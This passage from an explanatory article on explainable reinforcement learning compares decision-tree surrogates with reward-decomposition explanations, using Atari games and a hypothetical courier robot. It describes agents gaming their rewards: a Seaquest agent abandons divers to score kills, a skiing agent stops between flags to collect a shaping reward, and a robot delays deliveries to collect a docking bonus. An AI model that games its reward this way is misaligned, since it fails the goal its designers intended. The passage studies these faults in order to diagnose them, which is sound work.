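Because the two features are so closely related, the tree alone can't prove which one the network uses. The researchers therefore made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep agents that learned from images. Saliency maps for these ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they were playing for the right reasons.

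The agents' scores in the normal game did not reveal the fault. Removing the opponent from the inputs and retraining fixed it. The new agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent.

Splitting the reward would probably not have exposed this fault. The agent gains a point when it scores and loses one when the opponent scores, and it would expect to gain and lose about as many points whether it watched the ball, its own paddle or the opponent's.

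### Editing the tree

Kohler and colleagues found a milder form of the same fault in one of INTERPRETER's Pong programs. Only one of its six conditions used the opponent's height. They replaced that height with the ball's height, without retraining. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer did badly in a version where the opponent stops moving after each shot.

The researchers edited a Seaquest program to deal with a fault in the reward. According to the game's manual, players should rescue as many divers as they can, but the game gives the agent points for killing enemies and none for saving the divers it has collected. The agent therefore left the divers underwater. The researchers added a line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver's position reading is above zero. The share of games in which the program saved at least one diver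 rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

Fixing a fault in the surrogate program does not fix it in the original network, so an engineer must either use the edited program instead or retrain the network. The engineer then has to test the retrained network, because it may have learned another shortcut.

### Faults that show up in the reward

MacGlashan and colleagues used split rewards to find faults in their agents. In Lunar Lander, most components' predictions matched the actual returns, but the prediction for the landing reward stayed flat at the end of a flight when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the reward would come. The predictions improved when the researchers added a feature that measures how long the craft has been still. A tree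 would have missed this fault because it can't show that a feature is missing from its own inputs.

Another fault was that a two-legged robot learning to walk over obstacles often stood still early in training. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the penalty for falling influenced its actions far more than the reward for moving forward, and that the robot's model predicted almost no progress. Early on, the robot falls much more often than it walks, so it learns about falling first. When the researchers cut the penalty to a hundredth of its normal size and raised it gradually during training, the robot learned to move forward sooner.

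In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent a shaping reward based on its distance from the two flags of the next gate, to encourage it to ski between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags instead, which they corrected by also rewarding speed. A tree could have shown that the agent stops when it has a flag on each side, but not which reward it was collecting there. The researchers could guess the cause because they had just added the reward. With a dozen terms in the reward, they would have needed to split it, as in the Lunar Lander case studies where shaping rewards dominated the decisions.

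### One robot explained both ways

The courier robot shows how the two kinds of explanation differ when they describe the same policy. Suppose a tree fitted to it contains this rule:

Recharge if the battery is under 20% and the trip is over 50 metres

The robot now has 15 per cent of its battery left and an 80-metre trip ahead. The rule and the RDX from earlier answer different questions:

| Owner's question | Tree | RDX |
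|---|---|---|
| Why is the robot recharging? | The battery is under 20% and the trip is over 50 metres | It expects smaller penalties for running flat, collisions and wear |
| What does it give up? | No answer | 4.5 points for lateness and 0.5 for energy |
| How close was the decision? | No answer | 3 points |
| Would it recharge at 25%? | No | No answer for that state |

The owner could find the 20 per cent threshold without a tree by calculating an RDX at every battery level and seeing where the total changes sign. This is easy with two features, but with 50 it would take far too many calculations. The owner could not learn the 4.5 points for lateness from the tree.

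Two faulty versions of the robot show what each explanation can miss. The first, the clock robot, had long trips only in the afternoon during training, so it learned to judge the risk of running flat by the time of day. The second, the bonus robot, got a shaping reward for docking with less than 20 per cent battery, because its engineer wanted to teach it to find the charger. The table shows the RDX for recharging instead of delivering at once, always with a low battery and a long trip:

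| Sub-reward | Sound robot | Clock robot at 9:00 | Bonus robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running flat | +4.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Collision | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Wear | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Lateness | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Energy cost | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Docking bonus | none | none | +7.5 |
| Total | +3.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 |

In the afternoon, the clock robot and the sound robot have the same RDX. At 9:00, the clock robot delivers at once and risks running flat on the way. Its RDX makes this look like a reasonable trade of a small risk for punctuality. Simulating many such trips would show that the estimate for running flat is wrong, but not why. A tree could reveal the cause with the rule "recharge if the battery is under 20% and the time is after 14:00". The tree would reliably find this rule only if the recordings included some long trips in the morning. Otherwise the length of the trip and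 the time of day would predict the robot's actions equally well, as the ball and the opponent's paddle almost did in Pong.

The bonus robot follows the same rule as the sound robot, and the rule looks like ordinary caution. The RDX shows that the bonus robot recharges almost entirely for the docking bonus. Without the bonus, its own estimates favour delivering at once by 4.5 points, so it is making parcels late to collect a bonus that was meant as a training aid. The RDX shows this only because the engineer gave the bonus its own row.

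### Joining the two approaches

Researchers have combined each approach with other methods, but no published work seems to fit a tree to component Q-values. The closest tested combination comes from Septon and colleagues, who showed people reward bars for important states picked by HIGHLIGHTS. This covers more of the policy than explaining a single state does, but it gives no rule for the states HIGHLIGHTS doesn't pick. Septon and colleagues suggest that future work could offer users a set of explanation methods to suit different goals.

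*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines a surrogate tree with a causal model of how actions and quantities in the task affect one another. To explain an action, the method takes the tests that lead to it in the tree and keeps only those on the action's causal chain. This shortens the explanation and relates it to the action's effects, but the method doesn't split the Q-value.

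The missing combination would need only a small change to existing methods. Saulières describes decision trees that store a Q-value for each action in every leaf. The leaves could instead store component Q-values, averaged over the recorded states that reach each leaf. Subtracting one action's averages from another's would give an average RDX for the leaf, and its component differences would still add up to the difference between the two actions' average total Q-values. The courier's owner would then see both the rule for recharging and the usual reasons for it.

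However, an average can hide the reasons for an action. Suppose half the states in the "recharge" leaf have a difference of +6 for running flat and 0 for collisions, and the other half have the reverse. The leaf would show +3 for both, which is wrong for every state in it. Separating the two halves would not make an ordinary tree more accurate, because the robot recharges in both. A tree that also split states by the reasons for the action would avoid this, but it would need more leaves and be harder to read.

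A tree that predicts both actions and component Q-values would need two fidelity tests, one for action agreement and one for the error in the Q-values. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary tree and calculate separate RDXs for several recorded states in each leaf. If the RDXs within a leaf differ widely, its rule covers decisions made for different reasons.
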